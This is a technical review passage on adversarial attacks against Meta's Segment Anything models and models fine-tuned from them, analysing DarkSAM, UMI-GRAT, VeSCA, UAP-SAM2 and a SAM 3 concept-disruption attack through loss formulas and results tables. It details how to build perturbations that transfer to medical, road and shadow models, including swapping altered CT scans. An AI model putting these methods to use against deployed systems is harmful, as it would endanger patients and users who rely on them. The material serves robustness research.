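DarkSAM is much less effective against later versions of SAM. Zhou and colleagues found that it cut SAM's score by 98.25% but SAM 2's by only 22.26%. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a version of DarkSAM retrained on SAM 3 did no damage on average.

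### Why one image-centred attack failed and others worked

Han and colleagues conclude that image-centred attacks don't work as universal attacks. But Croce and Hein's universal attack, which is image-centred in the same sense because it compares each attacked image with its clean version, cut SAM's score by about four fifths at 8/255.

The budgets can't explain the difference, because Croce and Hein's was smaller. The results can't be compared exactly, because Han and colleagues measured overlap with SAM's own masks for the clean images, while Croce and Hein measured overlap with annotations. But random noise alone lowered the score on Han and colleagues' metric by 13 points, so a strong attack would probably have shown up there.

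The objectives differ more. Han and colleagues' failed attack computed its loss on masks, while Croce and Hein computed theirs on the whole embedding. In the DarkSAM experiments, a universal version of Attack-SAM lowered SAM's score for clicks by only 9.54 points on SA-1B and 2.91 on ADE20K, which supports the negative result for the mask loss. The two findings don't conflict, because they concern different losses.

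Two attacks contradict the explanation that a changing goal makes universal attacks fail. In Croce and Hein's attack, the clean embeddings change with every batch of images. DarkSAM trains on one image at a time, each with a new foreground and background, yet it lowered SAM's score on SA-1B to 0.14%.

How much of the image the loss covers may matter more. A loss on one click mainly reflects the object under that click, so its gradients may have little in common from one image to the next. Embedding divergence covers all 4,096 cells, and ten merged masks cover much of the image. Croce and Hein also combine ten images at each step, which averages out some of each image's peculiarities. Still, DarkSAM describes the improvement from one prompt to ten as gradual, so the number of prompts is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Raising the background scores may also help.

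Nobody has compared the three working attacks on the same encoder and images. The DarkSAM paper mentions the other two as concurrent work but tests neither. DarkSAM's scores on ViT-B look stronger than Croce and Hein's on ViT-H, but DarkSAM used a larger budget and attacked a smaller encoder.

### Prompt-free training and prompt-free use

DarkSAM describes its attack as the first "prompt-free" universal attack on SAM. The attack is prompt-free only in use, when the attacker adds the finished pattern to an image without knowing whether the user will click, draw a box or segment everything. Training uses ten chosen prompts per image, and the loss depends on the masks SAM predicts for them.

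The attacks by Han and colleagues and by Croce and Hein are prompt-free in both respects, so the attacker doesn't have to guess what prompts people will use. With DarkSAM, the attacker learns from the decoder which changes affect the masks, but risks fitting the pattern to one type of prompt, as the results for boxes show.

An attacker who doesn't know the user's prompt can therefore train a perturbation against encoder features or over many random prompts. The choice depends on which prompts the attacker can sample and how well the perturbation works on prompts it wasn't trained on. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, whose first author also led the work on DarkSAM, makes the same distinction. Its attack on SAM 3 uses the second method, training one perturbation on clicks, boxes and text together.

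## Attacking models fine-tuned from SAM (UMI-GRAT and VeSCA)

A hospital that wants software to outline organs in CT scans can fine-tune SAM's public image encoder, which means training it further on the hospital's own annotated scans. The hospital can keep the resulting downstream model and the scans private, but anyone can still download the original encoder. An attacker can use that encoder as the surrogate to compute a perturbation and hope that it transfers to the hospital's model.

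*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) introduced UMI-GRAT, an encoder attack developed for this situation. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced another encoder attack, VeSCA, and compared it with UMI-GRAT and several older attacks.

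SAM's mask decoder is of little use to an attacker here, because developers often replace it. For example, SAM-Road, the model in *Segment Anything Model for Road Network Graph Extraction* (2024), finds roads in satellite images. It keeps SAM's encoder but replaces the mask decoder with two others. One estimates whether each pixel belongs to a road or an intersection, and the other predicts which nearby points to connect. SAM-Road doesn't take clicks or boxes as input, so an attacker has no prompt to guess.

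The two groups tested models whose encoders differ from SAM's to varying degrees:

| Downstream model | Task | Change to SAM's encoder | Attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical SAM | Organs in CT scans | Small trainable matrices added to the weights (LoRA) | UMI-GRAT |
| SAM-Adapter | Shadows, camouflaged animals and objects | Small trainable networks inserted (adapters) | Both |
| SAM-Road | Roads in satellite pictures | Full fine-tuning | VeSCA |
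| Grounded SAM | Objects named in text | None | VeSCA |

Grounded SAM is not a fine-tuned model. It combines SAM with a detector that turns the text into boxes.

### Why the gradients disagree

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so a perturbation transfers poorly if many signs differ between the public encoder and the fine-tuned one. Small changes in the weights can reverse a sign. A change in one colour value reaches the loss by many routes through the encoder's successive stages. Each route contributes the product of the slopes along it, and the gradient is the sum of these contributions.

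Suppose there are two stages and two routes, and fine-tuning changes every slope by 10%:

| Route | Public encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1.8 × 2.7 = 4.86 |
| Second | 1 × (−5) = −5 | 1.1 × (−5.5) = −6.05 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1.19 |

The attacker raises the colour value because the public encoder's gradient is positive. On the fine-tuned encoder, this lowers the loss.

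Xia and colleagues write the general version for m stages. If Jᵢ holds the slopes of stage i, Δᵢ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding, the two gradients differ by

g · [ (J₁ + Δ₁)(J₂ + Δ₂) … (Jₘ + Δₘ) − J₁J₂ … Jₘ ]

The formula follows from the chain rule and shows how the gradients can differ, but the size of the difference depends on the fine-tuning. In the paper's measurements, an ordinary momentum attack moved the public encoder's embedding a long way, but moved the embeddings of the medical and shadow models much less. It moved the camouflage model's embedding almost as far as the public encoder's. Unlike CT scans, photographs of camouflaged animals resemble the pictures SAM was trained on, so the gradients seem to differ more when the new task is further from SAM's original one.

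### A universal starting pattern

UMI stands for universal meta-initialisation. The attack starts from a universal perturbation that the attacker prepares in advance, rather than from the clean image or random noise. Xia and colleagues reason that a weakness found across most images belongs to the encoder itself and is likely to survive fine-tuning. This is a plausible guess, but a perturbation that works on most images may still fail once fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights.

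The pattern has two jobs. It should distort the embedding of most images as it is, and a few further steps should turn it into a strong attack on any particular image. The second job is a problem for meta-learning, which looks for a starting point from which later optimisation is fast. The preparation uses a meta-learning method called Reptile:

1. Make two copies of the current pattern.
2. Improve the first copy on a training image with five gradient steps that raise the embedding divergence.
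3. Change the second copy by the smallest amount that brings the divergence on that image above a fixed threshold.
4. Move the pattern to the average of the two copies.
5. Go through the whole image collection in this way seven times.

If the pattern changes a colour value by +4, and the two copies end at +8 and +5, the new pattern changes it by +6.5.

The collection contains 10,000 images from SA-1B and 10,000 from ImageNet. The first copy alone requires 20,000 × 7 × 5 = 700,000 gradients, the same number as 70,000 separate ten-step attacks. But the attacker does this only once and can reuse the pattern on images for any downstream model.

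Before attacking a particular image, UMI-GRAT adapts the pattern with one FGSM step of four colour levels, meant to bring the average of the image's embedding closer to the average for natural images. The published listing adds the sign of the gradient, which would increase the distance, so a working version must subtract it. The attack then takes ten steps of two levels each. Because the pattern has already moved the embedding, the attack also avoids the zero gradient that Croce and Hein's loss has at the clean image.

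### Allowing for unknown changes

GRAT stands for gradient-robust attack. The attacker can't know the changes Δᵢ, so Xia and colleagues imitate them with random multiples of the public encoder's slopes. In the example with two routes, fine-tuning multiplied both slopes of the first route by 0.9, which corresponds to random factors of −0.1 and −0.1. The exact product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. To simplify the calculation, Xia and colleagues drop the terms in which random factors multiply each other, which gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

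This leads to a loss that also includes the encoder's intermediate results. Write dᵢ for the difference between the attacked and clean images in the output of stage i. The attack maximises

L = ‖ dₘ + (1/(m − 1)) · (ε₁d₁ + ε₂d₂ + … + εₘ₋₁dₘ₋₁) ‖

where the factors ε₁ to εₘ₋₁ are random noise, not the perturbation budget. For a single number in an encoder with three stages, the differences might be 4, 2 and 6, and the random factors 0.5 and −0.5. The loss then uses 6 + (2 − 1)/2 = 6.5 instead of 6.

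The encoder already computes the intermediate outputs, so the new loss adds little computation. Not counting the time to prepare the pattern, UMI-GRAT took 0.36 seconds per adversarial image on ViT-B with images of 512 × 512 pixels, compared with 0.32 seconds for the ordinary momentum attack. Attacks that average gradients over several copies of the image took up to 3.96 seconds.

The random factors only roughly model fine-tuning, which changes weights systematically to suit a task. The loss might also help simply because it rewards distortion in the intermediate stages as well as in the final embedding. A run with fixed factors would separate the two explanations, but Xia and colleagues don't report one.

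### UMI-GRAT on organs, shadows and camouflage

Xia and colleagues give the budget as 10 and the step size as 2 without naming a scale. In their illustration, they multiply the noise by 0.04, which is 10/255 rounded to two decimals, so the numbers are on the 0–255 colour scale.

The measure for organ segmentation is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and annotated masks divided by their combined size, with 100% being perfect. The measure for shadow detection is the balanced error rate (BER), the average of the percentage of shadow pixels the model misses and the percentage of other pixels it mistakes for shadow. The measure for camouflaged objects is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference per pixel between the predicted map and the annotation, on a scale from 0 to 1. A stronger attack lowers Dice and raises BER and MAE.

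The table combines the main results with tests of each component. The camouflage column is for COD10K, the largest of three image sets.

| Attack | Organs (Dice) | Shadows (BER) | Camouflage (MAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88% | 1.43% | 0.025 |
| Momentum attack | 40.83% | 4.31% | 0.214 |
| With universal start | 37.54% | 4.72% | 0.247 |
| With gradient-robust loss | 6.34% | 8.07% | 0.218 |
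| UMI-GRAT (both) | 5.22% | 12.46% | 0.248 |

On CT scans, UMI-GRAT removes almost all the correct segmentation, and nearly all of its advantage over the momentum attack comes from the gradient-robust loss. On camouflage, the new loss adds hardly anything, and the small gain comes from starting with the universal pattern. This fits the theory, since the gradients should disagree more on unfamiliar kinds of image. The universal pattern may also be less effective on CT scans because it comes from ViT-H and the medical model uses ViT-B. However, the pattern also helps little by itself on the shadow model, which uses ViT-H.

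On shadows, the universal start alone adds 0.41 points to the momentum attack and the new loss alone adds 3.76, but together they add 8.15, nearly twice the sum. Random variation is too small to explain this. In five runs on a subset of the images, UMI-GRAT averaged 10.10% (standard deviation 0.28) and the momentum attack averaged 3.05% (standard deviation 0.26).

A BER of 12.46% is nearly nine times the clean value, but the model still classifies most pixels correctly. Labeling every pixel "no shadow" would give a BER of 50%, because all the shadow pixels would be wrong and all the others right. *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* (2023), which introduced SAM-Adapter, reported a BER of 40.51% for the original SAM on this task, so the attack undoes only part of the improvement from fine-tuning.

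Combining UMI-GRAT with other attacks gave mixed results. Adding PGN, which averages gradients from points around the current image, raised the BER on shadows to 33.98%. Adding BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, reduced the BER to 7.00%, lower than with UMI-GRAT alone. The PGN result looks unstable, because the same combination averaged only 16.41% in the five runs on the subset.

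UMI-GRAT didn't always improve transfer between SAM's own encoders either. Xia and colleagues attacked 500 SA-1B images and ran SAM in segment-everything mode. With ViT-B as the surrogate, the mIoU on ViT-H was 15.41% under UMI-GRAT and 34.96% under the momentum attack. With ViT-L as the surrogate, UMI-GRAT was weaker, with an mIoU of 28.67% compared with 25.10% under the momentum attack.

### A triangle of adversarial images

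UMI-GRAT produces a single adversarial image, which may be too specific to the public encoder. VeSCA searches for a region of adversarial images and picks one from it at random. Qin and colleagues base this on earlier findings that adversarial images form high-dimensional regions and that the regions of different models overlap. An image from a broad region should therefore be more likely to fool the downstream model too.

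The regions are simplexes. A triangle is a simplex with three vertices, and every point in it is a weighted average of those vertices:

x = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃, with no negative weights and w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The point x is the centre of the triangle when the weights are equal, and the first vertex when they are 1, 0 and 0. Four vertices make a tetrahedron, and the same formula works with any number of vertices. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplexes. In geometry they must fit together along shared edges or faces, as triangles do in a mesh, but VeSCA optimises several simplexes separately.

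In VeSCA, each vertex is a complete adversarial image. Suppose a colour value is 120 in the clean image and 130, 110 and 126 in the three vertices. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the mixed image has a value of 124.8. If every vertex stays within the budget, every mixture does too. But where the vertices change a colour in opposite directions, mixing them cancels part of the change, so a random mixture usually has a weaker perturbation than the vertices.

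### The first vertex

VeSCA starts with a momentum attack of ten steps. Its loss combines Croce and Hein's push away from the clean embedding with a pull towards a target. The target c is the mean embedding of 40 random SA-1B images, and the attack maximises

L = |φ(x + δ) − φ(x)| − |φ(x + δ) − c|

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. Qin and colleagues call the pull domain re-adaptation. It is meant to bring an unfamiliar image, such as a satellite picture, back towards the kind of image on which SAM was trained.

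The push adds less than it may seem. Take one number in the embedding that is 0 for the clean image and 4 for the SA-1B mean:

| Value after the attack | Distance from clean | Distance from the mean | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The attack gains only by moving the number from the clean value towards the mean. If the number moves the other way or goes past the mean, the changes in the two terms cancel. The loss for the first vertex is therefore close to PATA's, except that the target is an average of many photographs. In Lu and colleagues' tests, too, pulling towards a target transferred better than pushing away from the clean value.

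The pull also chooses the very first step, because the push has no gradient there.

### More vertices and the volume term

VeSCA uses four simplexes with four vertices each. The first simplex starts at the vertex just found. To start the others, the attack cuts that image into a grid of 64 × 64 patches, rotates each at random and rearranges them. Qin and colleagues intend this to disrupt how the encoder relates patches to one another. At SAM's input size, each patch is 16 × 16 pixels, the same as the encoder's own patches.

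The attack then builds each simplex one vertex at a time, as their supplementary material describes:

1. Place the new vertex at the centre of the existing ones.
2. Draw several random points from the simplex formed by the old vertices and the new one.
3. Compute the average embedding divergence of these points from the clean image.
4. Move the new vertex to increase this average, and leave the old vertices fixed.
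5. After ten such steps, fix the new vertex too and add the next.

From the third vertex on, the objective also includes a volume term:

L = average divergence + λ · log(volume)

For a triangle, the "volume" is its area. If two vertices are 10 units apart and the third is 4 units from the line between them, the area is 20. Moving the third vertex to a distance of 8 doubles the area and raises its logarithm by 0.69. The term stops the vertices from gathering at one point, while the first term keeps the whole simplex in a region where the embedding is badly distorted. The weight λ adapts to the current volume. (A new vertex at the exact centre makes a flat triangle of area zero, which has no finite logarithm, so a working version presumably displaces it slightly.)

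Finally, the attack draws random weights and uses them to mix the vertices of a simplex into one adversarial image. According to the published formula, only one of the four simplexes contributes to that image. But the BER on shadows rose with the number of simplexes and peaked at four or five, so the implementation may combine them in a way the formula omits.

A larger ambiguity concerns the budget. The stated objective keeps every simplex within the budget, but the published listing never clips the vertices, so a vertex that starts near the edge could move up to another ten levels beyond it. The formula for rearranging patches also applies to the whole picture, which would replace the content of the photograph, so the implementation must either rearrange only the perturbation or clip the result. The public code repository, *SAM_VeSCA*, doesn't resolve these questions because it contains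 only a readme with a promise to tidy up the code.

### VeSCA against earlier attacks

Qin and colleagues followed the test procedure for UMI-GRAT, so their budget of 10 also means 10/255. They evaluated SAM-Road by recall, the share of the true road network that the model finds, and Grounded SAM by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a model finds the right objects with accurate masks. A stronger attack lowers both scores. MIM is the ordinary momentum attack on the encoder, and MANDA learns a probability distribution of perturbations and samples from it. The camouflage column here shows results on CAMO, a different image set from the one in the previous results table.

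| Attack | Shadows (BER) | Camouflage (MAE) | Roads (recall) | Grounded SAM (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.011% | 0.070 | 67.913% | 51.256% |
| Attack-SAM | 1.433% | 0.102 | 47.147% | 46.391% |
| MIM | 3.008% | 0.249 | 34.146% | 42.106% |
| ILPD | 4.597% | 0.312 | 30.129% | 40.554% |
| BSR | 4.987% | 0.187 | 28.620% | 36.135% |
| MANDA | 4.257% | 0.297 | 29.516% | 32.263% |
| UMI-GRAT | 11.960% | 0.307 | 22.964% | 32.839% |
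| VeSCA | 13.228% | 0.320 | 20.045% | 28.934% |

VeSCA is the strongest attack in every column. The table also includes an independent test of UMI-GRAT, which the paper spells MUI-GRAT. UMI-GRAT's BER on shadows is 11.960%, close to the 12.46% that Xia and colleagues reported.

The 12.7% improvement reported in VeSCA's abstract is its largest relative gain over the second-best attack, not the average. It comes from the road data, where recall is 22.964% under UMI-GRAT and 20.045% under VeSCA, a difference of 2.9 points. Across all seven measures in the full results, the relative gain averages about 6.2%. On the two camouflage datasets, the gains range from 1.2% to 4.5%.

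On roads, plain MIM lowers recall by 34 points, compared with 48 for VeSCA, so most of the damage doesn't require VeSCA. Recall measures only the share of real roads that the model finds, so it doesn't show whether the attacks made SAM-Road draw roads that don't exist.

### What drives the transfer

Qin and colleagues removed or replaced parts of VeSCA in a test on shadows. All these versions use simplexes.

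| Version | BER |
|---|---|
| With BSR's shuffling, no SA-1B term | 6.012% |
| With VeSCA's own shuffling, no SA-1B term | 6.258% |
| Started from UMI-GRAT's universal pattern | 10.763% |
| With the SA-1B term, without VeSCA's own shuffling | 11.517% |
| Complete VeSCA | 13.228% |

Most of VeSCA's strength on shadow detection comes from its target rather than its simplexes. Adding the SA-1B term to the version with VeSCA's own shuffling raises the BER from 6.258% to 13.228%. Without that term, VeSCA is only slightly stronger than the ordinary BSR attack and far weaker than UMI-GRAT.

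The table can't show how much the simplexes add, because no version uses the SA-1B term without them. VeSCA computes its first vertex with a momentum attack before it builds any simplex, so Qin and colleagues could have tested that image directly on the downstream model. Under MIM without the SA-1B term, the BER was 3.008%. If the first vertex alone reached 11% or 12%, most of the later computation would be unnecessary.

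It is also unclear why the SA-1B term works. Qin and colleagues attribute it to closeness to SAM's training data, where the gradients of the two encoders should agree better. But any fixed natural-looking target might be enough, whatever its source. The result stabilizes once the average includes more than 40 images, which suggests that the mean embedding captures features common to most photographs. The new decoder could also contribute, since it was trained on embeddings of shadow pictures and may fail when an embedding looks like the average of unrelated scenes.

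Targets made from 40 ImageNet pictures, 40 shadow pictures and one SA-1B picture would help distinguish between these explanations. The test on shadows is also weak evidence about the other tasks. On camouflage, where the images already resemble SA-1B, VeSCA and UMI-GRAT differ so little that the term may hardly matter.

Qin and colleagues provide some evidence that the simplexes form stable regions. They compared the image at the centre of each region with five random images from the same region. The difference in damage was below 10% on most measures and about 11% at most. Overall, it was smaller than for MANDA. A random image from VeSCA's region is therefore about as effective as the one at its centre, but this doesn't show that either is better than a single well-chosen image.

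### Do attacks on the whole model overfit?

Attack-SAM performs worst in every column of the comparison, behind even the plain momentum attack on the encoder. Qin and colleagues conclude that perturbations made using all of SAM overfit and so transfer less well to downstream tasks. In their published abstract, they also say that VeSCA reduces overfitting by using only the encoder.

The comparison doesn't show that Attack-SAM overfits, because it leaves out the attack's score on SAM itself. Attack-SAM may have been weak there too. Its strength depends heavily on the clicks, as Zhang and colleagues found when they raised the number from one to 100, but Qin and colleagues don't say which clicks or how many they used. If they attacked a single click on a tree, there is little reason to expect much damage to the segmentation of a shadow elsewhere in the picture.

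The shadow BER of 1.433% under Attack-SAM matches the 1.43% that *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* reports for SAM-Adapter without any attack, whereas Qin and colleagues measured a clean value of 1.011%. The match may be a coincidence, but the small effect of Attack-SAM on shadows is too uncertain to support much of an argument.

Grounded SAM offers a better test of the explanation that Attack-SAM overfits to SAM's mask decoder. If it does, the attack should work better on models that keep the decoder than on models that replace it. Grounded SAM keeps both the encoder and SAM's approach to prompts, yet Attack-SAM lowers its mAP by only 4.9 points, compared with 9.2 for MIM and 22.3 for VeSCA. On SAM-Road, which has new decoders, Attack-SAM lowers recall by 21 points. The measures differ, but a new decoder can't explain the weak result on Grounded SAM. The change from clicks to the detector's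 boxes is a more likely reason, since DarkSAM's perturbations also lost much of their effect when the attacker trained on clicks and the user drew boxes.

Research on other models also supports this explanation. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attached separate networks for classification and segmentation to DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. An attack through one of these networks did the most damage to that network's task but transferred poorly to the other, while an attack on the encoder's features damaged both. Because the encoder's weights stayed the same throughout, the experiment isolates the effect of changing the task, unlike the comparison on SAM's downstream models.

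In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 public encoders, using four fine-tuning methods and four datasets, and tested about 20,000 pairs of surrogate and target. Attacking the public encoder alone was generally more effective than attacking through a complete surrogate classifier built with limited knowledge of the target, and was often nearly as effective as a white-box attack. An attacker who has the encoder may therefore gain little by guessing the rest of the model.

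The results of both studies support encoder attacks when the attacker doesn't know the final task, but neither study involves prompts. One prompt-based baseline with unspecified clicks isn't enough to show whether the same holds for SAM. A fair test would attack SAM's masks with many clicks and boxes, use the same momentum, budget and number of steps as MIM, and report the damage to both SAM and the downstream models. DarkLLM, which Sun and colleagues trained on several prompts per image, would be a stronger baseline than Attack-SAM.

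### What the attacker still needs

UMI-GRAT and VeSCA don't need the downstream model's training data, but they do need the image it will process. To disrupt the organ model, an attacker must obtain the patient's scan, perturb it and swap in the altered file before the software reads it. This is easy for someone submitting their own photograph to a service, but much harder for someone outside a hospital. An attacker could in principle add UMI-GRAT's universal pattern to an unseen scan, but Xia and colleagues always follow it with steps computed on the image, so their results don't show how well the pattern works alone.

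The attacks also need ordinary photographs, though not from the victim model's data. VeSCA uses 40 images from SA-1B, while UMI-GRAT uses 20,000 images for its preparation, half of them from SA-1B.

VeSCA needs less preparation than UMI-GRAT but much more computation per image. Qin and colleagues report 1.07 seconds per step for VeSCA, 0.48 for UMI-GRAT and 0.37 for MIM. VeSCA takes 130 steps, ten for the first vertex and ten for each of the 12 later ones, whereas UMI-GRAT takes ten after its preparation. If every later step takes the reported time, VeSCA needs about two minutes per image and UMI-GRAT about five seconds. Running the four simplexes in parallel on four graphics cards shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. No baseline was given a comparable amount of computation, so some of VeSCA's advantage may come from the longer search.

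Neither attack lets the attacker choose which error the model makes. For example, an attacker can damage the road map but can't make a chosen road appear in it. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) aims to cause a chosen error, which is harder, and also assumes the attacker has only a public encoder.

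## Attacks on SAM 2 and SAM 3

The attacks described so far target models that treat each image separately. SAM 2 follows an object through a video from a single prompt, and SAM 3 can find every object that matches a short phrase. In both models the image encoder still computes its embedding without using the prompt, so the weakness that encoder attacks exploit remains. But a mask now depends on more than the current image's embedding, so corrupting that embedding may no longer be enough to spoil the mask.

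### Memory in SAM 2 and concepts in SAM 3

Suppose a user clicks on a dog in the first frame of a video. SAM 2 segments the dog and stores features of that frame in a memory bank. For each later frame, it computes a new embedding, combines it with the stored features and predicts the dog's mask without another click. The bank holds features from the prompted frame and several recent ones, so if an attacker changes only frame 20, SAM 2 still has good features from earlier frames. But bad features that enter the bank can damage masks on frames the attacker never changed.

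SAM 3 adds text prompts. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a detector and a tracker that share one image encoder. The detector takes a noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and combines it with the image embedding after the encoder has finished. It then proposes candidate objects and scores each one. The tracker uses a memory inherited from SAM 2 to follow the objects through a video. Users can still select a single object with a click or a box.

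The detector also computes a presence score, one number for the whole image that estimates whether the concept occurs in it at all. The final score of candidate i is

sᵢ = qᵢ · p

where p is the presence score and qᵢ is the probability that the candidate matches the phrase, given that the concept is present. With q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the final score is 0.72. If the program keeps candidates above 0.5, an attacker who lowers p to 0.5 removes every bus at once, because even a candidate with q = 0.98 now scores only 0.49. This can happen without an attack. According to *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026), a low presence score can block every detection even when another part of SAM 3 responds to the concept.

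### Older attacks on SAM 2

Zhou and colleagues found that five attacks that fooled SAM largely failed on SAM 2. They then optimised each attack directly on SAM2-T, the smallest SAM 2 model, so the results below don't depend on transfer from SAM. The test clicks differed from the prompts used in the attack.

The table averages their results over three video datasets (YouTube-VOS, DAVIS and MOSE) and over still frames from the same datasets. It gives the mIoU between SAM 2's masks and the annotations, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The universal perturbations had a budget of 10/255 and the others 8/255. Without an attack, SAM 2's mIoU averaged above 76%.

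| Attack | Loss computed on | Universal, video | Universal, stills | Per sample, video | Per sample, stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | General baseline | 49.0% | 55.4% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| Attack-SAM | Masks | 63.2% | 61.2% | 48.9% | 45.1% |
| S-RA | Masks | 59.2% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 47.1% |
| DarkSAM | Masks, image frequencies | 58.8% | 60.6% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| UAD | Embedding | 52.2% | 56.6% | 54.5% | 47.6% |
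| UAP-SAM2 | Masks and embedding | 37.7% | 42.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% |

Every older attack leaves SAM 2 with more than 45% overlap. On video, UAD is stronger than the three attacks on SAM's masks when a single perturbation has to work on every sample, but weaker than Attack-SAM and S-RA when the attacker can fit the perturbation to each sample.

### Two explanations for the resistance

According to Zhou and colleagues, SAM 2 is resistant because it stores the first frame's prompt, which guides segmentation throughout the video, and because it links frames to one another. In one test, they optimised a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame and added it to every frame. SAM 2 still followed the object, even at a budget of 32/255.

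For the second explanation, they attacked one frame in the middle of a video. That frame's mask changed little, because the memory still held features from clean frames. When they also perturbed the earlier frames, the mask became noticeably worse. They showed both results with example images.

Neither explanation accounts for the results on still images, where SAM 2 has no earlier frames to use. DarkSAM's universal pattern leaves SAM 2 at 60.6% on stills, slightly higher than on video. Much of the resistance must therefore come from the rest of the model. Zhou and colleagues mention SAM 2's newer architecture and more varied training data as likely reasons.

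Memory can also preserve the damage from an attack. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) compared a perturbation shared by all frames of a video with one applied only to the prompted frame. They used the largest version of SAM 2.1 and gave it the correct mask of the object as the prompt. The table shows J&F, the average of scores for overlap and outline accuracy, over four video datasets. SAM 2.1 scored 87.15 without an attack.

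| Attack | Whole video, 8/255 | First frame only, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM | 76.56 | 61.50 |
| DarkSAM | 72.75 | 57.57 |
| UAD | 66.88 | 43.47 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 58.67 | 33.36 |
| DistractAttack | 50.97 | 19.56 |

All five attacks do more harm when they perturb only the first frame, at half the perturbation budget, than when they perturb the whole video. A perturbation for one frame can fit it closely, whereas one for the whole video has to work on every frame. The damaged features then stay in memory while the model processes the later, clean frames. Gebremedhin and colleagues' DistractAttack also steers SAM 2 towards other objects in the scene that resemble the target.

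These results qualify the claim that attacks on the first frame fail. Zhou and colleagues tested only DarkSAM this way, and it is one of the weaker attacks in the table.

### Random prompts and three losses (UAP-SAM2)

UAP-SAM2, which Zhou and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, makes one universal perturbation for all frames of all videos. The attack divides each frame into regions and places a random prompt in each to avoid depending on particular prompts. Zhou and colleagues tried 8 to 512 regions and got the best results with 256.

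The loss has three parts:

- The mask loss pushes pixels of the object towards the background and keeps background pixels there. DarkSAM, by contrast, tries to turn the background into foreground.
- The feature loss pushes the attacked frame's embedding away from the average embedding of several altered copies of the clean frame. It also pulls the embedding towards frames from other videos.
- The memory loss lowers the cosine similarity between the embeddings of consecutive attacked frames.

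For example, two consecutive frames of a running dog might have embeddings with a similarity of 0.95. If the attack lowers it to 0.6, the features in memory become a poor guide to the next frame. (The published formula adds the three parts, but the first falls as the attack succeeds while the other two rise. A working version must reverse some of the signs.)

The loss therefore uses both the encoder and the mask decoder. UAD was the encoder-only baseline, and the comparison depends on the prompts used to make the perturbation. With clicks, UAP-SAM2's universal pattern brings mIoU on video 14.5 points lower than UAD does. With boxes, mIoU under UAP-SAM2 rises to 47.8%. UAD uses no prompts, so its result stays at 52.2% and the gap shrinks to 4.4 points. When Zhou and colleagues used boxes to make a separate perturbation for each sample, UAD was the stronger attack on average, with an mIoU of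 54.5% against 56.2% for UAP-SAM2.

Zhou and colleagues also state that UAP-SAM2 is consistently stronger on video than on still images, which would suggest that disrupting the memory helps. The universal patterns made with clicks on SAM2-T fit this claim, but the per-sample version is stronger on still images. In a separate test, removing any of the three losses weakened the attack.

The patterns also transferred to other datasets, other SAM 2 models and SAM2Long, a version for long videos. Zhou and colleagues tried two simple defences: removing some of the model's weights, and adding spatter or colour changes to the images. Both lowered SAM 2's accuracy on clean videos and did not restore it on attacked ones.

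### Lowering the concept score (Universal Concept Disruption)

Wang and colleagues posted Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), an attack on text prompts in SAM 3, as a preprint in August 2026. It adds the same perturbation to every image and minimises

L = 0.5 · L(score) + 0.15 · L(area) + 0.5 · L(Dice) − D

where D is the embedding divergence described earlier, scaled by the length of the clean embedding. The score loss lowers the ten highest final scores, each of which is the product of a candidate's own score and the presence score.

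The area and Dice losses apply to candidates that remain above the threshold. The area loss shrinks the three highest-scoring masks, and the Dice loss lowers their overlap with the masks from the clean image. If a mask moves from a dog to an equally large patch of grass, the area loss stays the same but the Dice loss falls.

Wang and colleagues trained the perturbation on only 100 images, with up to four phrases per image and a budget of 8/255. Every phrase named something in the image, so the attack is meant to hide objects, not to make SAM 3 find absent ones. UCD lowered SAM 3's average precision (AP), the measure used earlier for Grounded SAM, from 59.43% to 18.73%, averaged over five datasets. AP fell only to 56.73% with a budget of 4/255, but to 5.81% with 16/255.

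Using text prompts in training strengthened the attack. Replacing them with an 8 × 8 grid of clicks left a remaining AP of 26.42%, and using one phrase per image instead of four left 46.00%. When Wang and colleagues kept four phrases but shuffled them between images, the remaining AP was 27.71%, so using more phrases helps the attack even when they don't match the image.

They describe the presence score as a new point of attack, but their own test gives this idea only partial support:

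| Score that the attack lowers | Remaining mask AP |
|---|---|
| Presence score only | 57.34% |
| Candidates' own scores only | 37.45% |
| Product of the two | 18.73% |

Lowering the presence score below 0.5 would remove every mask, so the attack on presence alone evidently didn't lower it that far for most images. This may be because the loss uses probabilities, which makes the gradient weak when the raw score is high, as in the attack on SAM's training loss. Presence scores from before and after the attack would test this explanation, but Wang and colleagues don't report them.

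UCD uses the encoder and the parts of SAM 3 that produce scores and masks. Wang and colleagues also tested an encoder-only baseline, a universal version of the gradient-robust loss from UMI-GRAT. The baseline left 21.76%, only three points more than UCD. On LVIS, a dataset with many object categories, the difference was 1.3 points. The tests used about 100 images per dataset and three rounds of sampling. An attack can therefore do most of the damage without using SAM 3's scores or masks.

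### From SAM 3 to SAM 3.1 and video

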